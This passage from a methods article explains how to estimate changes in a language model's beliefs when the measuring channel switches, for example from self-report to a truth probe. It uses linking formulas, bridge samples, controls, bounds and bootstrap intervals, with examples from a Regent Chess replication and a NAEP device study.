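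A sham event of this kind can also help estimate belief change in a study that used A before the event and B after it, if the model's original state is still available. The researchers start two copies of the model from that state, give one the real event and the other an irrelevant text of the same length, and read both with B. In the example, the probe reads 0.65 in the first copy and 0.55 in the second. The difference is +0.10, calculated without the earlier self-report. The result depends on the sham resembling the real event in everything that affects the probe except the reason to change the belief.

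### Two channels in both states

Reading both channels before and after gives two estimates of the update, here +0.08 and +0.10. Geng and colleagues used this design with three channels. *Not One Belief* compares a frozen probe, stated confidence, answer likelihood and the truth probability on the same transcripts. It also keeps the first turn the same and changes only the user's next message, which might be a plain request to answer again or a confirmation that the answer was correct, so each channel's readings after different messages share a starting point.

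Every channel should cover every type of proposition. If researchers use a judge for political claims and multiple-choice questions for scientific ones, they can't separate a difference between topics from a difference between channels. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, because the benchmarks weren't designed to test each concept in each format. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a task structure or score format ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same concept.

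The two channels need not update by the same amount, because their slopes may differ. With enough propositions, researchers can estimate how the channels relate before the event and check whether the relation still holds afterwards. In the example, the relation before the event is probe = 1.25 × self-report − 0.30. The later self-report of 0.76 predicts a probe reading of 0.65, which matches the observed reading. If the probe had read 0.75 instead, at least one channel would have changed relative to the other.

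This check can't identify which channel changed, and it misses any drift the channels share. A third channel may help if it agrees with one of the first two. But if training has taught a model to hedge, its self-report and a judge's score of its essays could both fall while its belief and the probe's reading stay the same. A researcher who trusted the two channels that agree would then wrongly conclude that the belief had changed.

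### A bridge sample

Sometimes researchers can read only some propositions with both channels. They may have self-reports on 1,000 claims but activations for only 100, or they may lose access to channel A before the event. A bridge sample then provides a formula for the rest. Linear linking, the simplest method in Moses's survey, matches the means and standard deviations (SDs) of the two channels:

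linked score = mean of B + (SD of B / SD of A) × (score on A − mean of A)

Suppose that the beliefs in the bridge sample have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and that the readings contain no noise. The self-reports then have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.16, and the probe scores have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The earlier self-report of 0.68 becomes

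0.45 + (0.20 / 0.16) × (0.68 − 0.60) = 0.55

The later probe reading is 0.65, so the update is +0.10, as it should be. The researchers never needed to know θ.

The bridge sample has to cover a wide range of beliefs, because a single point can determine only the offset between two scales. *Rating the Raters* (2026) used a single point to compare how people and language models rate hate speech, shifting all the human item difficulties by the amount that made one item match on both scales. The resulting comment scores had a rank correlation of 0.916, but two items still changed places in the order of difficulty, which a constant shift can't correct.

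In educational testing, it is difficult to test the same people twice because they get tired or learn from the first test. Testing programmes can reverse the order for half the group to estimate the effect of order, or give each version to a random half of the population. Researchers with access to a model's saved state can avoid the problem by starting a separate branch from that state for each channel they read.

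When the 2024 US National Assessment of Educational Progress introduced a new laptop, schools randomly assigned pupils to the old tablet or the laptop in a ratio of 13 to 12 (Donoghue and Xu, *2024 NAEP Digital Device Bridge Study for Mathematics and Reading*). Everyone took the same test. Average item scores in mathematics differed by 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.29, and none of the differences within subgroups was significant. However, some subgroup estimates were very imprecise, such as a difference of 5.6 scale points with a standard error of 5.8. Because just over half the pupils used the old device, the programme could have continued its trend from them alone if the devices had not been comparable. A belief study can take the same precaution by continuing to use the old channel for part of the sample.

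### When linking fails

Testing specialists reserve the word "equating" for links that make scores interchangeable. Moses lists six requirements for equating. The two tests must measure the same thing, under the same conditions, with equally high reliability. It must not matter to test-takers at any level which test they take. The conversion must be the same in every subgroup, and converting in one direction must be the exact inverse of converting in the other. A self-report and a probe measure under different conditions, and they will rarely be equally reliable. Researchers can still link them, but the result applies to the kind of proposition in the bridge sample.

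The conversion between two measures can differ between subgroups. For one pair of total scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance tests, the conversion differs for men and women, largely because mathematics makes up half of the SAT total but a quarter of the ACT total. Similarly, a truth probe that responds partly to familiarity may need one conversion for famous facts and another for obscure ones. Researchers can fit the conversion formula separately to each type of fact and compare the results for the same self-report.

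Unequal reliability distorts the slope, because noise increases a channel's standard deviation. If the self-report in the example has a reliability of 0.64 and the probe has almost no noise, the self-report's standard deviation rises from 0.16 to 0.20, and the ratio of standard deviations falls from 1.25 to 1.00. The linked score is then 0.53 instead of 0.55, and the update appears to be +0.12. To correct this, researchers multiply each standard deviation by the square root of that channel's reliability, which they can estimate from repeated readings.

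Regression is an alternative that multiplies the uncorrected slope by the correlation between the channels, here 0.80. It gives the best prediction of a probe score from a single noisy self-report. The right choice depends on how the targets entered the study:

| Conversion | Linked score for 0.68 | Update if 0.68 is the average of claims chosen by subject | Update if researchers chose claims because they scored 0.68 |
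|---|---|---|---|
| Linking, corrected for reliability | 0.55 | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| Regression | 0.51 | +0.14 | +0.10 |

The true update is +0.10 in both cases. When researchers choose claims by subject, noise largely cancels out of the average, so regression adds an unnecessary correction. But if they choose claims for their high self-reports, noise has inflated those reports, and only regression corrects for this. The methods give similar results near the mean of the bridge sample, so the safest bridge sample has about the same average self-report as the targets.

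Converting readings of individual propositions from one channel to another requires a strong correlation between the channels. Moses cites an argument that testing programmes should publish conversions only when two tests correlate at 0.866 or more, because predicting a person's score on one test from their score on the other then halves the uncertainty about it. Stated confidence and option probability correlate at only 0.3 to 0.4, and a saturated self-report is even harder to convert.

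A linking formula can also be accurate before the event and wrong afterwards. If further training raises the probe's offset from −0.05 to 0.05, the later probe reading becomes 0.75. Converting the earlier self-report still gives 0.55, so the study reports an update of +0.20 when the true update is +0.10. A larger bridge sample from before the event would only estimate the outdated formula more precisely. Reading a few propositions with both channels after the event would reveal the change, but not which channel caused it.

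### Regent Chess

In *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, Joshi (2026) applied a bridge to models' beliefs in a game. In Regent Chess, a player can secretly transfer the king's royal status to another piece, and whoever captures the opponent's royal piece wins. On each turn, the model gives the probability that particular opposing pieces are royal. The software tracks which piece is royal, so Joshi can compute the average squared error of these probabilities. The main score is this error minus the error of a guess that treats all the opponent's remaining pieces as equally likely to be royal. A positive score means that the model did worse than this guess.

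An earlier study had found a positive score for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. With rebuilt test software, Joshi found a smaller positive score for the same model. To find out how much the new configuration might matter, Joshi then ran the old and rebuilt configurations on that model on the same day, with 100 games each:

| Run with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
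| Original, old configuration, 60 games | +0.0696 | 0.0428 to 0.0937 |
| Later replication, old configuration | +0.0530 | 0.0329 to 0.0714 |
| Same day, rebuilt configuration | +0.0101 | −0.0036 to 0.0234 |

In the replication, the original finding recurred when the configuration stayed the same. On the same day, the rebuilt configuration lowered the score by 0.0429 (95% interval 0.0182 to 0.0667). A researcher with only the original and rebuilt runs might have concluded that Google had improved the model.

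The comparison doesn't completely isolate the measuring instrument, because six things changed together, including whether the model gave its move and its beliefs in one reply or two, and how much it could think first. Extra thinking may have improved the beliefs themselves. The two configurations also ran one after the other rather than alternating, and the score leaves out malformed answers, so each configuration was scored on its own set of cases.

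The difference between the original run and its replication was −0.0166, with an interval from −0.0483 to 0.0157, so it is unclear whether the model changed between the two runs. Adding games to the replication would have narrowed the interval only a little, because with 60 games in the original run it could not get narrower than about ±0.025. The size of the first sample limits the precision of every later comparison with it, which is a reason to take more readings than seem necessary before an event.

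Under the rebuilt configuration, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored +0.0242 in a separate set of games and the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash scored −0.0131, a difference of 0.037. Comparing the original run with the newer model would have given 0.083. Joshi warns against reading much into the size of these figures, because the newer model named about eight pieces per turn and the older one between four and five, which affects the average error. The change of sign is better evidence that the newer model's beliefs are more accurate than the simple guess. The models also differ in size class, so the improvement may not be due to the newer release itself.

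Joshi also compared answer formats in pairs, by asking for beliefs in two formats at the same point of the same game. The standard format let the model name some pieces and assign the remaining probability to "other". When the model had to give a probability for every surviving piece instead, the share of valid answers fell from 90.4% to 24.6% in the main test. The model usually left out a surviving piece or included one that was no longer there.

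When the software supplied the list of pieces and the model returned only a row of numbers, more answers were valid, but reordering the list changed the answers 2 to 15 times as much as asking again did. Attaching each number to a named piece did not fully solve this. Reordering the list still changed the answers by an average of 0.18, on a scale where 1 means two answers share no probability. Joshi could calculate this difference for only 49 of 85 positions, because the others had too few valid answers.

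Joshi fixed the decision rules for these tests in advance, and the rules used no information about whether the beliefs were correct. Researchers who compare channels for a study of belief change can do the same. If they choose a channel after seeing which one shows the larger update, the selection will exaggerate the effect.

### Unchanged controls without a bridge

If a study uses only instrument A before and only instrument B after, propositions on which the model's belief did not change can replace a bridge sample. Their apparent update comes entirely from the change of instrument, so researchers subtract it from the targets' apparent update. In the example, the target's measured value goes from 0.68 by self-report to 0.65 by probe, an apparent update of −0.03.

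| Controls' belief throughout | Self-report before | Probe after | Apparent update of the controls | Estimate for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.55 | −0.13 | −0.03 − (−0.13) = +0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.25 | −0.19 | −0.03 − (−0.19) = +0.16 |

Controls that start at the target's level of belief recover the true update. Controls that start at 0.30 give an estimate 0.06 too high, because the gap between these channels depends on the level of belief. The error is the difference in slopes times the difference in starting beliefs, or 0.20 × 0.30.

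Researchers can avoid this error by using both groups of controls. The line through the points (0.44, 0.25) and (0.68, 0.55) has a slope of 1.25 and an intercept of −0.30, which is the same formula a bridge sample would give. Controls at many levels therefore provide a link as well as a correction. They also have one advantage over a bridge sample from the first state, because their later readings include any change that the event made to channel B for all propositions alike.

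Matching on the first score works less well when that score is noisy and the two groups differ. Suppose the candidate controls' average belief is half a standard deviation below the targets', and belief accounts for 80% of the variance in self-reports (ω = 0.80). By Sočan's formula, a control and a target with the same self-report still differ in expected belief by 0.5 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.10 standard deviations. That difference is small, and Sočan found the error consistently negligible when the groups' averages differed by up to 0.2 standard deviations and their ω values by up to 0.05. Drawing controls and targets from the same pool with the same selection rule is better still, because regression to the mean then affects both groups equally.

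The main weakness is the assumption that belief in the controls did not change. As the previous section described, training on documents about one invented company made models more likely to treat other invented companies as real. If the event raises belief in the controls by 0.04, their apparent update shrinks from −0.13 to −0.09, and the estimate for the target falls to +0.06. Controls on a distant subject are less likely to change but more likely to have a different offset or slope. Researchers can report separate estimates from close and distant controls.

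### Bounds when nobody can read the earlier state again

A developer may withdraw a model or delete its weights before anyone has read it with the new channel. If there are no suitable controls either, researchers can only put bounds on the gap between the channels. The change on the new channel's scale is the apparent update minus this gap, so bounds on the gap give bounds on the change.

In the example, the apparent update is −0.03. If the probe's earlier reading could have been anything from −0.05 to 0.95, its full range, the change lies between −0.30 and +0.70. These limits require almost no assumptions, but they don't show whether the belief rose or fell. Researchers could get narrower limits by reading several similar models with both channels. If they found gaps from −0.20 to −0.05 at comparable self-reports, and the gap in the missing model was also in this range, the belief rose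 by between 0.02 and 0.17. If the range extended to +0.05, the change could be anything from −0.08 to +0.17.

Reporting the gap at which the conclusion would reverse also helps. Here the belief rose if the probe would have read less than 0.65 before the event, which means a gap below −0.03. A reader who knows the two channels can judge how plausible such a gap is without relying on the researchers' limits for it.

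The five changes of judge version in Sunkavalli's study moved average scores by between −133 and +125 points out of 1,000. If a new version of a judge gave later texts an average score 0.20 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and the change in its severity was within that range, the texts themselves would account for a rise of between 0.08 and 0.33. If the average score were only 0.10 higher, the change due to the texts could be a rise or a fall. But this range comes from five version changes and one set of school essays, so a change of judge could easily have a larger effect on another task. Researchers who kept the early texts don't need such bounds, because they can score those texts with the new judge.

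### Resampling propositions

An interval for the average update should show how much the result depends on the particular propositions in the study. The bootstrap estimates this by repeating the analysis on resampled data:

1. Draw as many propositions as the study contains, at random and with replacement, and keep all the readings of each proposition together.
2. Resample the bridge sample or the controls in the same way, and estimate the conversion formula again.
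3. Convert the earlier scores and calculate the average update.
4. Repeat these steps several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If several propositions concern one implanted fact, researchers should resample whole facts rather than individual propositions. Joshi likewise resampled whole games, because beliefs within a game depend on one another. If a study uses only one debate transcript, the interval accounts for variation across propositions but not across debates.

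The second step matters because the conversion formula is an estimate. Donoghue and Xu report that the American assessment added a term for linking error when comparing its 2024 results with earlier years. *NAEP Variance Estimation During Transition to Digitally Based Assessment*, a note from the US education statistics agency (NCES), describes how to estimate this error when the link comes from random samples tested on paper and on screen.

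A small bridge sample can account for most of the uncertainty in a corrected update. Suppose the difference between two readings of a proposition has a standard deviation of 0.07. With 400 target propositions, the average apparent update has a standard error of 0.0035. If the correction comes from a separate bridge sample of 25 propositions, the correction has a standard error of 0.014, and the corrected update has a standard error of about 0.0144. Adding thousands of targets would barely reduce that error, but a bridge sample of 400 would reduce it to about 0.005.

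### What to report

A short list is enough for readers to tell which design a study used and to repeat its readings:

- the model's exact name or version, the dates of both readings, and the sampling and reasoning settings
- the full prompt, scale and scoring rule of each channel, with the version of any judge and the layer, position and training statements of any probe
- the average reading for every combination of channel and state, including the combinations that are missing
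- the number of refusals, malformed answers and ambiguous answers in each state, and what happened to them
- the conversion formula, if there is one, with the size, subject matter and state of the bridge sample and the reliability of each channel
- the apparent updates of the controls and of the reversed wordings, alongside those of the targets
- the reference channel, the update in that channel's units, and the unit of resampling behind its interval
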